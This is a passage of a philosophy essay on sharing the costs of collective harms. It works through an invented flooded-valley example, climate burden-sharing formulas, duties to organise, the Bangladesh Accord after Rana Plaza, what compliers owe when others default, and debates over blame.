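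In the valley, we could read the second and third parts as a sequence. Suppose nobody should be left with less than £400,000. The landowners would first pay by area as far as they could, so A and B would pay £100,000 each, C and D £400,000 each and E £200,000. That raises £1.2 million, and E, the only rich landowner, would also pay the remaining £800,000. E may object to paying half the cost for a tenth of the ditches, but nobody becomes poor and everyone with spare money pays towards their own ditches.

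Page prefers a different sequence. He would first use ability to pay to decide which agents should pay at all, then divide the cost among them according to benefit, and finally adjust each share for contribution to the harm. If A and B were exempt, C and D would each start with a quarter of the cost and E with half. E's share would then fall because E drained so little, though Page does not say by how much.

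In *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change*, Vanderheiden applies different rules to different costs instead of mixing them. Countries would share the cost of cutting emissions by fairly dividing what the atmosphere can still absorb, regardless of past emissions. They would share the cost of protecting people from warming according to their responsibility for causing it. The valley has a similar choice between closing ditches, which would reduce the flooding, and building a bank, which would keep the water out of people's homes.

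Caney thinks both kinds of reason apply to both kinds of cost. Past emissions used up part of a shared resource, so they affect who should now cut back. A poor person who pollutes because of unjust circumstances should not necessarily have to pay for a sea wall. Caney's objections are convincing, though Vanderheiden is right that the two tasks help different people and that money spent on one does not replace the other.

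### A weighted formula

The most common way to mix the rules is to give each one a weight:

share = a × contribution share + b × benefit share + c × capacity share, where a + b + c = 1

For example, if the three weights are equal, E's share is the average of 10%, 40% and 70%, which is 40%. A's is 15%, B's is 11.7%, and C's and D's are 16.7% each. If contribution has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the shares become 21% for A, 15% for B, 18% each for C and D, and 28% for E. The shares always add up to 100%, because each column does and so do the weights.

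The table shows what each landowner would pay towards the £2 million under the rules so far.

| Rule | A | B | C, D (each) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor pays | £600,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 | £200,000 |
| Beneficiary pays | £200,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 | £800,000 |
| Ability to pay | £100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 | £1,400,000 |
| Equal sacrifice, no exemptions | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
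| Contribution down to a £400,000 minimum, E pays the rest | £100,000 | £100,000 | £400,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Formula, equal weights | £300,000 | £233,000 | £333,000 | £800,000 |
| Formula, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | £420,000 | £300,000 | £360,000 | £560,000 |

Both versions of the formula narrowly avoid A's shortfall. With a weight of 0.6 on contribution, A would lose 84% of what A has and E would lose 8%. With equal weights, A would still lose 60%.

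Giving capacity more weight therefore does not guarantee that poor contributors can afford their bills. We could ignore each landowner's first £400,000 when calculating capacity, much as the Greenhouse Development Rights proposal for sharing climate costs ignores income below $9,000 a year. But if contribution and capacity had equal weight, A would still owe £275,000, because most of A's bill comes from contribution. To protect A, we would have to apply the minimum to the final bill, which would leave a shortfall to cover in the way Collins suggests.

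### Choosing the weights

Somebody has to choose the weights, so the result can be less objective than the arithmetic makes it look. A, B, C and D would each pay least if only capacity counted, while E would pay least if only contribution counted. In a vote, the first four could make E pay £1.4 million. If the decision had to be unanimous, E could refuse to pay more than £200,000.

Climate campaigners have also had to choose weights. Oxfam's 2007 index gave equal weight to contribution and ability to pay. The Greenhouse Development Rights proposal, from the group EcoEquity, gave 60% to ability and 40% to responsibility. Page finds no good argument for either pair of weights. The weights matter less when the same agent scores highly on every measure. On Oxfam's figures, the United States had 51.4% of the responsibility and 36.0% of the ability, so it would pay about 44% with equal weights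 and about 42% with EcoEquity's. By contrast, E has 10% of the contribution and 70% of the capacity, so E's share could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on the weights.

Caney thinks nobody can justify such weights without a wider theory of what people are entitled to. He is probably right that facts about the harm alone cannot determine them. The landowners could still reach a defensible agreement without a full theory, for instance by settling the weights before anyone has measured profits or wealth.

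### Double counting

E may complain that the formula counts the same money twice. The garden centre's profits count as a benefit, and whatever E has saved from them counts again as capacity. One possible answer is that benefit and capacity are separate reasons for E to contribute. The money came from draining the land, and it is also available to pay for the flood bank. Similarly, the rescuer on the mountain who is both strong and the injured climber's sister has two reasons to go.

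If the landowners did correct for double counting, E would pay more and the smaller landowners would together pay less. Suppose that draining has earned them £2.5 million in total and that they still have all of it. This money makes up half the resources of A, B, C and D but only a seventh of E's, so leaving it out when measuring capacity raises E's capacity share from 70% to 80%. With equal weights, E's bill goes up from £800,000 to about £867,000.

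A second kind of double counting arises when one principle stands in for another. Page suspects that ability to pay seems fair partly because we assume that rich countries caused the problem. McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, defends ability to pay in its own right and argues that it can also stand in for historical responsibility. Someone who gives ability to pay a large weight because it stands in for historical responsibility should not add a separate term for contribution, which would count the same responsibility twice.

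### Measurement

Small choices about data can change a bill as much as the weights do. Suppose £5 million of E's resources is land that E cannot sell without closing the garden centre. If we count only the other £2 million, E's capacity share falls from 70% to 40%, and with equal weights E's bill falls from £800,000 to £600,000. The method for measuring contribution also matters. If the village floods only when all five have drained their land, the Shapley value gives each of them 20% of the contribution, and with equal weights A's bill falls from £300,000 to about £233,000.

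The climate indexes have similar problems. Oxfam exempted countries that scored below 0.9 on the UN's Human Development Index. Portugal scored 0.904 in 2004 and 0.897 in 2005, so whether it had to pay depended on which year Oxfam used. Oxfam counted emissions starting in 1992 and EcoEquity starting in 1990. Page objects that these start dates favour Russia and other countries whose economies collapsed around then, because most of their heavy emissions came earlier.

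### Which rules people accept

People may be more willing to pay if they think the rule is fair, so researchers have asked them which rules they prefer. In a survey of more than 3,400 people in China, Germany and the United States, respondents in all three countries ranked the main principles in the same order, with holding countries accountable for their emissions first and ability to pay second. But the survey did not tell people what each principle would cost them or their country, as Anderson, Bernauer and Balietti (2017) point out in *Effects of fairness principles on willingness to pay for climate change mitigation*.

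In one survey, climate negotiators did something closer to choosing weights for the formula. Researchers contacted 5,840 people, mostly from delegate lists for the UN climate conferences in Cancún and Durban, and analysed answers from 329 in 112 countries. Each respondent divided 100 percentage points among seven rules and an open category. Fewer than 3% chose a single rule. On average, respondents gave 19.3% to current emissions, 18.8% to emissions since 1990 and 14.0% to ability to pay. The seven rules did not include beneficiary pays. With so few replies, and none from India's delegation, the averages are only a rough guide to what negotiators think.

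These answers only partly match the delegates' self-interest. Delegates from Brazil, China and South Africa, whose emissions were growing fast, gave less weight to current emissions than delegates from other developing countries did. But European Union delegates gave equal emissions per person a weight of 20.3%, while those from most developing countries gave it 9.5%, although people usually expect that rule to help poor countries.

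Lange, Löschel and colleagues, in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, surveyed people involved in climate policy worldwide. They found that what each equity rule would cost a country could explain how much respondents thought that country supported it. The answers reflect what negotiators believe about each other as well as what countries do. Respondents also tended to attribute better motives to their own region than to others.

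Anderson and colleagues recruited 414 participants online to play an ultimatum game for real money. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split something and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Here the two players had to split the cost of preventing a climate catastrophe, which was 30 units of the game's currency. Each began with between 30 and 125 units and had added between 0 and 25 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the second player rejected the split, the catastrophe might happen. The researchers paid players according to what they had left in one randomly chosen round.

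Proposers offered to pay less when the other player was richer or had added more to the risk. Proposers' own wealth and contribution made no significant difference to their offers, except among the more altruistic. Responders, however, were willing to pay more when they were richer or had added more to the risk, whatever the proposer's position. Contributions mattered just as much when players received them at random as when they chose them, which suggests that people may accept some responsibility for a position they inherited.

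The game could not show whether people cared more about wealth or contribution, because the two were almost perfectly correlated. Many responders also said they accepted offers in order to avoid the catastrophe, so fear may partly explain the pattern. An earlier laboratory study by Gampfer, with university students, found that proposers did offer more when they were richer or had contributed more, but it did not examine how the other player's position affected their offers.

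People's answers reflect their moral values as well as their self-interest. In *Morality and Climate Policy Attitudes*, Stötzer and Zimmermann (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that moral universalists, who care about distant strangers much as they do about people close to them, were more likely to support sharing climate costs internationally. Universalism also helped predict whom respondents chose when asked who should pay.

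If the landowners resemble the players in the game, each will notice the others' wealth and ditches first when proposing weights. They may judge a proposal from someone else, such as the parish council, more fairly than one of their own. They would still need to know what their money was buying, since agreeing to pay 28% of the cost does not build any of the flood bank.

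## Turning shares into tasks

Suppose the landowners agree on their weights and A accepts 21% of the cost. The flood bank still needs an engineer to design it, permission from the council and a contractor who can start before the autumn rain. If all five landowners are responsible for the bank, each may assume that one of the others has phoned the engineer.

Miller warned about this problem with duties that fall on everyone collectively. Young is probably right that people can discharge the duty only by acting together, but that does not determine who should start. For example, an invented buyer, Ruth, orders shirts from factories in Dhaka for a mid-sized British clothing firm. She chooses the suppliers and negotiates prices and delivery dates, and her manager judges her on the profit her shirts make. She suspects some of the factories are dangerous but cannot inspect them herself. If she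 alone moved her orders elsewhere, the factories would probably find other customers.

On Young's model, Ruth shares responsibility with her firm, its customers and the people who sew the shirts, but she still needs to know what specifically she should do. A useful answer would give her a task that she has the power to carry out and that combines with what others are doing to make the factories safer.

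### States first, then citizens

Miller gives the duty first to agents that can already make and enforce rules. In the first of his two stages, an international agreement caps global emissions and gives each state a target and a date for meeting it. In the second, each state divides the work among its people and firms. It might tax the industries that emit most, or give every citizen a carbon budget that they can exceed only by buying part of somebody else's.

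Miller starts with states for two reasons. The first is practical. If a treaty gave every person a target directly, each would be tempted to exceed it, and no organisation could stop them. The second is self-determination. Climate policy affects jobs, economic development and heating bills, and societies disagree about what is fair. They may differ, for example, on whether to subsidise pensioners when cleaner energy raises prices. Miller wants each country to settle such questions itself, ideally by democratic debate, and expects people to comply more readily with rules they have helped to choose.

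Miller disagrees with pessimists who think such a scheme would need a world government to enforce it. He expects states to keep to an agreement they regard as fair, provided they can see others doing the same. He therefore wants an international body to set the targets, monitor progress and identify the states that fall behind.

States that choose their own rules can still choose unfair ones. In Collins's example of five teenagers who move furniture, the group might vote four to one that Gareth, its poorest member, should always pay the medical bills. An equal split can also be unfair, because Tim has less reason to be careful next time if the others help pay for his stumble. Under Collins's rule that costs should follow the sources of the duty, a state could not put its carbon costs on whichever group has the fewest votes.

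Miller's two stages do not help Ruth much yet. He would probably turn first to the workers' own state, Bangladesh, as with the Filipino home workers. But as Zheng reports, Young thought governments in developing countries tolerate sweatshops partly because stricter labour rules may send investors elsewhere. Britain could require clothing firms to check their suppliers' buildings, and Ruth's firm would then probably give some of the checking to her. Until one of the two governments acts, she has little to do except campaign for a law.

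The approach works better for climate change than for the clothing trade, because states already negotiate over emissions and can control much of what happens within their borders. In the clothing trade, one country has authority over the factories, while much of the money is in other countries.

### A duty to organise

For some harms, no existing body can take on the task. Iwaki calls this the coordination problem. Even if it is clear how much each affluent person can do about global poverty, a single donation or protest achieves little unless many others join in. He proposes a worldwide democratic forum where people could agree on a remedy and divide the work. No such forum exists, so somebody would have to create it first.

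In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins argues that when a remedy needs a group that does not yet exist, individuals have a duty to take steps towards forming it. Without this duty, it seems that nobody would have to do anything. A mere crowd can't have a duty to act, because only an agent that can make decisions can have one. No individual has a duty to do what only a group could achieve, because an agent can't have a duty to do what it is unable to do. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to provide the remedy. The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2018), in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics*, adds that its members must then do the jobs it gives them, monitor it, and press it to act if it neglects the task.

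A collective need not be large or formal. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), Collins counts three friends at the beach as a collective if they talk until they agree on where to have lunch, because they have a way of reaching decisions and each is committed to the result. Environmentalists are only a coalition, because they share a goal and are disposed to work together but have no common procedure for making decisions. Strangers sunbathing on the same beach may be neither, and Collins calls any such collection of agents a combination.

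Rival clothing brands are probably a combination too. Collins says the same of bankers, since each may care only about their own bank's survival. Members of a coalition can plan their own part on the assumption that the others will do theirs, but Ruth cannot assume that her competitors will insist on safe buildings just because she does.

Her duty to organise therefore begins with finding out what others are willing to do. She could ask which other firms use the same factories, contact their buyers and propose that the firms share the cost of an engineer. If two of them agree, she can take the plan to her manager. If they all refuse, she might try a trade association or a union instead. Collins calls these actions responsive because each depends on what others have done. Kahn thinks it fair to judge individuals on steps like these, so Ruth has not failed in her duty just because her competitors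 refused.

Kahn and Collins differ over who has to organise. Collins's duty can fall on anyone who could help by forming a group. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn 2023) assigns the duty to people whose actions will otherwise keep contributing to the harm. Kahn's earlier article compares it to the duty to take precautions when putting on a fireworks display. People may light the fireworks, but they have to reduce the risk to everyone else. In the valley, Kahn's duty falls on the landowners, while Collins's might also cover the water company. Kahn also accepts that people have a general duty to promote justice, so she could still say that the company has some duty.

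People could instead try to stop contributing to the harm. Kahn objects that they would have to withdraw from much of social life, and that one person's withdrawal would hardly ever help a victim. She makes an exception when serious harm will happen before anyone can organise. People should then avoid the kind of action that causes the harm, if enough restraint could help prevent it. For example, if Ruth sees photographs of cracked columns in a factory building, she should not place an order there while the brands are still negotiating.

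The weakness of a duty to take steps is that it is hard to say how many are enough. Kahn limits the burden to what is reasonable given how serious the injustice is, but on a loose reading someone could fulfill the duty by attending meetings for years. Ten buyers might also each start a separate group. The duty gets people to begin, but the group they form still has to assign them specific tasks.

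### Using the roles people already hold

Ruth may object that reforming the clothing industry is not her job. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System*, answers that it is her job to be a good buyer, which includes thinking about how the trade affects other people.

Zheng, a philosopher, defines a social role as a set of expectations that apply to someone because of their relationships with others, and that people maintain by rewarding or penalising one another. The expectations never cover every detail, so people have to interpret them. One teacher may think a good teacher keeps a professional distance and takes attendance, while another may think a good teacher jokes with students and forgives absences. Zheng calls such a personal interpretation a role-ideal. People work out a role-ideal by asking what the role is for and how it could serve that purpose better, and they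 may push the limits of the role when they act on their answers.

On Zheng's view, social structures are made up of people performing their roles. So Ruth's buying is part of the trade whether or not her orders change how many people get hurt, and she can't escape responsibility by pointing out that another buyer would take her place.

Roles also give people ways to influence others. A professor can sign an open letter to the university's administration, which may give a sympathetic dean more room to resist other pressures. Zheng thinks Young relied too much on pressuring powerful agents, because companies and governments are constrained too. If only one part of a system changes, pressure from the other parts tends to undo the change, so Zheng wants people throughout the system to push for change at the same time.

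This is less exhausting than it sounds, because Zheng mostly asks people to consider injustice in decisions they already have to make. Parents choosing a school, for example, could visit neighbourhoods they would otherwise ignore. The journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones went further and persuaded her husband to send their daughter to a segregated, low-income school in Brooklyn. She had seen that even a few middle-class families made neglect less likely, though she did not think one family could transform the school.

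Zheng's proposal gives Ruth the clearest instructions of the three, and following them is an ordinary part of a buyer's work. She can ask for an engineer's report before she approves a supplier. She can stop changing designs after the factory has cut the cloth, since late changes lead to rushed work and overtime. When her manager wants a lower price, she can show that it would leave the factory nothing for repairs.

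Ruth's manager, however, may think a good buyer gets the cheapest shirt on time. Zheng admits that the model does not choose between competing role-ideals, and that people can change a role in ways that make injustice worse. Zheng replies that no theory of responsibility can settle such disagreements, and that arguing about them is part of how structures change. This is fair, but a colleague who believes poor customers need cheap clothes will push in the opposite direction from Ruth and can claim to be doing the job just as well.

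Some roles seem unjust however well someone performs them. Zheng answers that being good in such a role may mean working to abolish it. During the civil war in El Salvador, for example, women used their traditional standing as wives and mothers to organise protests against the military government, which found it harder to repress them in those roles. A restrictive role can therefore be useful, but it is a stretch to say that someone who undermines an unjust role is performing it well.

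If Ruth rejects a dangerous factory and her competitors do not, her shirts will cost more than theirs and she may lose her bonus. Zheng's proposal gives her tasks but cannot ensure that anyone else does theirs. She could use her position to push her firm to enter an agreement that also binds its competitors.

### How the Bangladesh Accord divided the work

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,000 workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year, legally binding agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Bangladeshi unions also signed, and campaign groups signed as witnesses. By July 2015, 220 brands had joined, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

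The agreement split the general duty to make factories safe into separate jobs.

- Each brand paid an annual fee that rose with the volume of clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000. A brand that bought more therefore paid more, as under the contributor-pays rule, but the cap favoured the very largest buyers.
- Engineers who worked for neither the brands nor the factories inspected the buildings. The Accord published their reports, along with a schedule of repairs for each factory.
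- Factory owners had to carry out the repairs and were the first in line to pay for them. The brands had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs affordable, for instance through loans, joint investment or direct payments. They also had to stop buying from owners who refused to make repairs after warnings.
- Disputes between brands and unions went first to a steering committee, in which both sides had equal numbers and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. Either side could then take the case to binding arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the award.

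The signatories had created what Collins calls a collective, because they had a procedure for making decisions and had committed to following the results. If Ruth's firm had signed, she would only have had to check that the Accord had not suspended a factory before placing an order there. Her competitors in the scheme would have had to do the same, so she would have been less likely to lose business by refusing a dangerous supplier.

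It was less clear who would pay for the repairs than who would pay the fees. A brand could say its prices were high enough, an owner could say they were too low, and outsiders had little information about either side's profits. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration for not making suppliers repair their buildings promptly and not helping to make the repairs affordable. Both cases were settled, one for $2.3 million. So the brands could not treat the promise as only an aspiration, though two cases over five years do not show that most brands paid their part.

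### Evidence on the Accord and the Alliance

A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, declined to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in the same year. Like the Accord, the Alliance lasted five years, inspected factories and required repairs, but no union was a party to it.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions in equal numbers, with a neutral chair | A board of company and outside directors |
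| Highest annual fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Could unions take a company to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Factories | More than 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Reported repairs by 2018 | About 85% | About 93% |

The repair rates do not show that the Alliance's design worked better. It had fewer factories, and some of them supplied members of both schemes, so an engineer's report for one could lead to repairs that both counted. A scheme's percentage also rises when it drops a factory that has made no repairs. The rates are also not evidence that repairs required binding arbitration, since the company-led Alliance reported many. Both schemes could threaten a factory with the loss of several customers at once, and that threat may account for many of the repairs.

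The repair rates are also limited because they count the hazards owners have dealt with, and a factory that has replaced all its exit signs may still lack a working fire alarm. Nobody can directly measure how many collapses or fires the inspections prevented.

The economist Laura Boudreau tested one part of the Alliance's work more rigorously in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many did not comply properly. Boudreau chose at random which of 84 factories that supplied Alliance members would have the requirement enforced first. Those factories complied more fully and improved slightly on measures of safety, and she found no sign that enforcement reduced wages or employment. Because she chose at random, the two groups are unlikely to have differed in other ways at the start. But the experiment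 lasted less than a year and tested only safety committees, so it does not show the effects of the expensive building repairs.

The Accord's effect on wages across the industry is harder to isolate. Bangladesh raised the monthly minimum wage for garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka in December 2013, so comparing wages before and after the Accord would mix its effect with that of the increase.

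Brands can also respond to a disaster by leaving. The economists Pamina Koenig and Sandra Poncet found in French customs data that importers the press had linked to Rana Plaza reduced their imports from Bangladesh relative to other importers. This probably reflects bad publicity more than the Accord, whose signatories had promised to maintain their orders for the first two years. That promise mattered because an owner who expects to lose customers has little reason to borrow money for a sprinkler system.

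### The Accord in 2026

More than 190 brands signed a second agreement in 2018, which included a plan to hand the work over to a Bangladeshi organisation. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, or RSC, took over in June 2020. According to Textile Focus, manufacturers, brands and unions govern it together, and it operates under a licence from the Ministry of Commerce.

The manufacturers had a much smaller part in the original scheme, although their buildings needed the repairs. They now help run the inspections that apply to them, which may make them more willing to accept repairs but also gives them more power to object. The Indian Textile Journal reported that when brands and unions announced a new international agreement, the president of the manufacturers' association said the announcement undermined the council's independence.

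That agreement, the International Accord, now also covers Pakistan, where inspectors had visited 351 factories by March 2026, according to IndustriALL. The federation says the agreement covers about 2.5 million workers in Bangladesh. It also says that the renewal negotiations were slow and sometimes precarious, and that some brands left. The International Accord counted 300 signatory brands in September 2026.

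The scheme has also taken on more tasks. Its complaints service originally handled only safety complaints, so it could not process many of the others it received. Just Style reported that an expanded service would begin with about 1,000 factories and cover all of them from May 2026.

The repairs remain unfinished more than 13 years after the collapse. The scheme has improved safety at more than 2,000 factories, but hundreds still have hazards that inspectors found and owners have not fully fixed, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. The current Bangladesh agreement runs until 31 December 2026, and brands and unions have been preparing to negotiate its renewal.

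### Signs that the tasks will not get done

A group can look busy long before it achieves anything. The landowners might meet every month, elect a chair and publish minutes, and still have no money to hire an engineer. A budget shows that the members have accepted a cost. The Accord's fees paid for inspectors, but the repairs were slower, partly because each one needed a separate funding agreement.

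Another bad sign is a task without a date. If the plan says "The landowners will build the bank as soon as practicable", A can wait for planning permission and B can wait for A, and the village could flood again before the bank is built. A better plan would require A to submit the application by 1 March and C to hire a contractor within six weeks of approval. Dates do not guarantee that anyone will act, as the late repairs in Bangladesh show, but they let other people see who is holding up the work.

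A task may also go to someone who cannot affect the result. Ruth's firm could order her to guarantee that no supplier secretly passes work to an unsafe workshop, but she sees only invoices and finished shirts. To prevent such subcontracting, the firm has to give her money for inspectors and the authority to cancel orders. In the valley, the parish council could accept responsibility for keeping the reservoir low in winter, but the water company controls the valves.

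## When some do not do their part

Suppose the landowners agree to give contribution, benefit and capacity equal weight. E then owes £800,000 of the flood bank's £2 million cost, and refuses to pay. Unlike a dead or bankrupt contributor, E could pay, with £7 million available. The other four owe £1.2 million between them and would have £1.8 million left after paying it, so together they could also cover E's share.

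### What the others owe

Miller ends his climate lectures with the same problem on a larger scale. He supposes that states have agreed on fair targets for cutting emissions, but some then refuse to sign, or sign and do little. The willing states could meet only their own targets, cut further to make up for the defaulters, or do less than they promised, for instance by matching what states do on average.

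The table shows what each response would cost the four willing landowners. In the last row, they match the average rate of compliance, which is 80% because four of the five would pay in full and E pays nothing.

| Response | A | B | C, D (each) | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only their own shares | £300,000 | £233,000 | £333,000 | £1.2m |
| Cover E's share too, in proportion to the money each has left | £389,000 | £352,000 | £630,000 | £2m |
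| Match the average | £240,000 | £187,000 | £267,000 | £0.96m |

The best reason for the other four to cover E's share is that the villagers' homes flood regardless of who defaulted. If two children are drowning and one of the two adults at the pond walks away, most people would expect the other adult to pull out both children if there is time. On Singer's view, the four should keep paying until they begin to suffer.

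But the four would lose far more than dry clothes. A would give up 78% of what A has, and C and D 63% each. The result also depends on how they divide the extra cost. If they split E's share in proportion to their own bills, A would have to pay £500,000, all that A has. If nobody may be left with less than £400,000, A and B can add nothing, and C and D can add about £267,000 each, which still leaves £267,000 unpaid. So the four can cover the gap together only if some of them become poor.

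Miller thinks that states should not normally have to take up the slack when others refuse to do their share of a common task, because requiring this is unfair and gives the defaulters a reason to do even less. The philosopher Liam Murphy defends a similar limit on duties to help others in general, arguing that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone complied.

Miller allows that consequences might outweigh fairness between states if the world is close to an environmental disaster that only further cuts can prevent. This exception could cover a lot, because Miller's theory of remedial responsibility starts from suffering that is too bad to leave alone. If the yearly flooding of people's homes is that bad, the four have a reason to pay more than their shares. Miller adds that states that meet their targets and go no further are not open to the same criticism as defaulters,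 even when disaster is close. That seems right for the valley too. The villagers can demand £800,000 from E, but they can only ask, not demand, that C pay more than its share.

The worry about encouraging defaulters is weaker if the other four neighbours pay the builder now, treat the extra money as a loan to E, and pursue E for it later. This is easier for neighbours with a signed contract than for states, which seldom have a court that can make another state pay. Miller suggests that states that meet their targets could make trade agreements conditional on other states meeting theirs.

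Doing less has some appeal because it keeps costs equal among those who pay. Miller thinks this argument is weaker when compliance varies widely, as it does in the valley. Doing less can also start a race to the bottom. Once the four reduce their payments to 80%, the average of all five falls to 64%. If the four match that average, it falls to 51%, and after ten rounds they would be paying about a tenth of what they owe. In theory, those paying less could raise their payments to the average instead, but Miller clearly doubts they would.

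He also argues that a state acts wrongly if it does less than its share, whatever other states do. Under a fair agreement, each state's permitted emissions would be harmless if every state kept to its limit. A state that keeps to its limit can therefore say that the harm comes from the others' excess, but a state that exceeds its limit cannot, even if its neighbours have exceeded theirs too.

So Miller concludes that each party should do its full share. For emissions this usually achieves something, since every tonne that a state avoids reduces warming a little. But £1.2 million buys three-fifths of a flood bank, which may keep out no water. Nor can the four blame E for all of the harm, because the 90 hectares they drained were enough to flood the village even if E had never dug a ditch. They might do better to choose a remedy that doesn't need E. If the village floods only when at least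 60 hectares are drained, the four could keep it dry by filling in the ditches on 41 hectares. E could not stop them, though they would lose the income from that land.

The four could also threaten not to pay unless E does. Miller says it is sometimes justifiable to threaten something one would not be justified in doing, if the threat brings a reluctant party into the agreement. A party might also make part of its cuts, wait for another to respond, and then make the rest. If these tactics fail, the party still has to comply in full.

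When Miller gave his lectures in 2008, the United States said it would accept binding targets only if China and India did. China said it would keep its commitments only if the developed countries cut their emissions first and transferred technology. Miller finds the American condition indefensible except as a bargaining tactic, since a rich country owes its share anyway. He considers China's condition more reasonable, because a country that is still escaping poverty may need the promised help to comply.

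### Nussbaum's objection

Suppose the four do nothing, and the village floods. In the spring, someone tells E that E should have paid. If E's responsibility was entirely forward-looking, E could reply, that spring and every spring after, that last winter is over and the only question now is what to do about the next one.

In her foreword to Young's last book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that someone who does not take up a responsibility is, once the time has passed, "guilty of not having shouldered" it (quoted in Smyth 2021, *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*). She thinks this follows from the meaning of "ought", since someone who ought to pay and does not has done something wrong. If nobody could ever be guilty in this way, people could ignore the responsibility every year, and it is hard to see what having it would amount to.

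Young says that people should not be blamed for contributing to an injustice, or for trying and failing to correct it, but that others can and should criticise them for doing nothing, doing too little, or doing something that makes matters worse. She ends the chapter of *Responsibility for Justice* on responsibility across borders by calling for, among other things, "a measure of indignation". But it is hard to be indignant with E without blaming E a little. Smyth thinks that blame and moral criticism do not differ psychologically at all, and that someone who had just faced a barrage of criticism would hardly be comforted to hear that nobody was blaming them.

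Smyth nevertheless defends Young against the charge of contradiction. He reads her idea of responsibility as working like the word "tomorrow". "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. In the same way, it could be true in October that E is responsible for paying, and false in February that E was. This makes Young's view consistent without making it attractive. Smyth himself doubts that people could use such an idea, because they could not feel that the responsibility had vanished.

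A better reply concedes that the responsibility sometimes refers to the past. Kahn accepts in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* that any theory that assigns tasks will later allow people to judge whether someone did them. On her view, people are to blame for failing to take steps towards collective action, not for the original harm. So E is not to blame for draining 10 hectares when it was legal, but is to blame for refusing to help once the duty was clear. Just as Ruth was not at fault when her competitors refused, C is not to blame for the missing flood bank if C paid on time and spent the autumn trying to persuade E.

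Russell (2026) similarly describes political responsibility as a duty to monitor and manage social systems, and argues that people who neglect this duty can deserve blame even if nobody is culpable for causing the unjust outcome. An essay in Boston Review gives a more general reason to expect blame. We put great energy into urging people to do what morality requires, so it would be strange to lose all interest once they refused, and nobody can sustain that attitude.

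This reply works well for E, who owed a definite sum by a definite date, but less well for a shopper who shares responsibility, in Young's sense, for the clothing trade and may choose how and when to act. Shoppers who did nothing this year may intend to act next year, so nobody can identify a moment when they failed. Nussbaum's objection is therefore strongest against responsibilities that nobody has turned into specific tasks.

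### Whether blame puts people off

Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, describes her worry about "blame-switching", in which everyone who contributes to a problem points to someone else. A might point to E's profits and E to A's 30 hectares, and both might blame the council for allowing houses on the flood plain. All of these points could be true, but arguing about them could easily take up the months in which they should have been building the bank. Young also thought blame encourages people to dwell on the past and look for a culprit, even though a structural harm may not have one.

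Smyth answers that people feel guilty whether or not anyone blames them. He begins with four excuses that Young herself listed: the system leaves people no choice, their own effect is too small to matter, their families come first, or the problem is somebody else's job. He concludes that people make these excuses to suppress guilt or shame. If so, a campaigner who avoids blaming homeowners for a housing shortage will still make many of them feel ashamed.

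He then asks what would move people to act if these feelings did disappear. Compassion could, but a compassionate person who fails to help will normally feel regret or guilt. Someone angry at an unjust system will find it hard not to be angry at those who do nothing about it, including themselves. Smyth argues more generally that emotions reflect what people value, so someone who hopes for a result will be disappointed when it does not come. He adds that Young's model leaves no room for praise. If a campaign wins cheaper housing, its members should presumably be allowed to feel proud, and that pride is also about the past.

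Smyth is probably right that no political movement could do without these emotions, but Young may not have meant to forbid them. In the passage he relies on, Young says that the purpose of studying how an injustice arose is not to praise or blame, which is compatible with people feeling guilty when they learn about it. Smyth also says that most of us ignore people in Sandy's position to avoid compassion and the guilt that would follow, which supports Young's worry.

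Smyth proposes talking about reasons for action instead of responsibility. Many people refuse to take part in an unjust system even when their refusal makes no difference, because they could not live with themselves otherwise. He thinks this sense of integrity explains much activism. It may also lead people to withdraw when they should be organising. E could fill in the ditches on those 10 hectares and have a clear conscience while the other 90 hectares went on flooding the village.

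Guljar defends Young by arguing that people can be held to account through public pressure, whatever they feel. He would also allow sanctions, such as barring executives from office or ordering a company to change how it produces things, if their purpose is to change the structure and not to give anyone what they deserve. He requires that a sanction target someone who has power over the problem and benefits from it, that the affected people want it, and that it help them organise. A sanction on E would probably meet these conditions. But the threat of a sanction gives E a reason to pay only if E can avoid it by paying, so even a purely forward-looking sanction has to depend on what E did.

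Both sides cite the campaign against sweatshops. Guljar says it succeeded by organising pressure on powerful companies, not by making all consumers feel guilty. Barry and Ferracioli think blaming companies such as Nike made it easier to mobilise ordinary people, who wore the shoes and felt involved. They also suggest severe poverty gets less attention than sweatshops partly because it is harder to find someone to blame for it. Both accounts may be true, since a campaign can blame a company while asking its customers only for help.

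### What the experiments add

Smyth reports finding no direct test of his claim that compassion brings guilt with it, but he mentions some indirect evidence. Studies have found that more empathetic people tend to feel more guilt. A large study of nurses found that those most prone to guilt over their patients' suffering were also more vulnerable to burnout. These findings suggest that compassion and guilt often go together, but the link with burnout is a concern if guilt is meant to be a long-term motive, because exhausted people help less.

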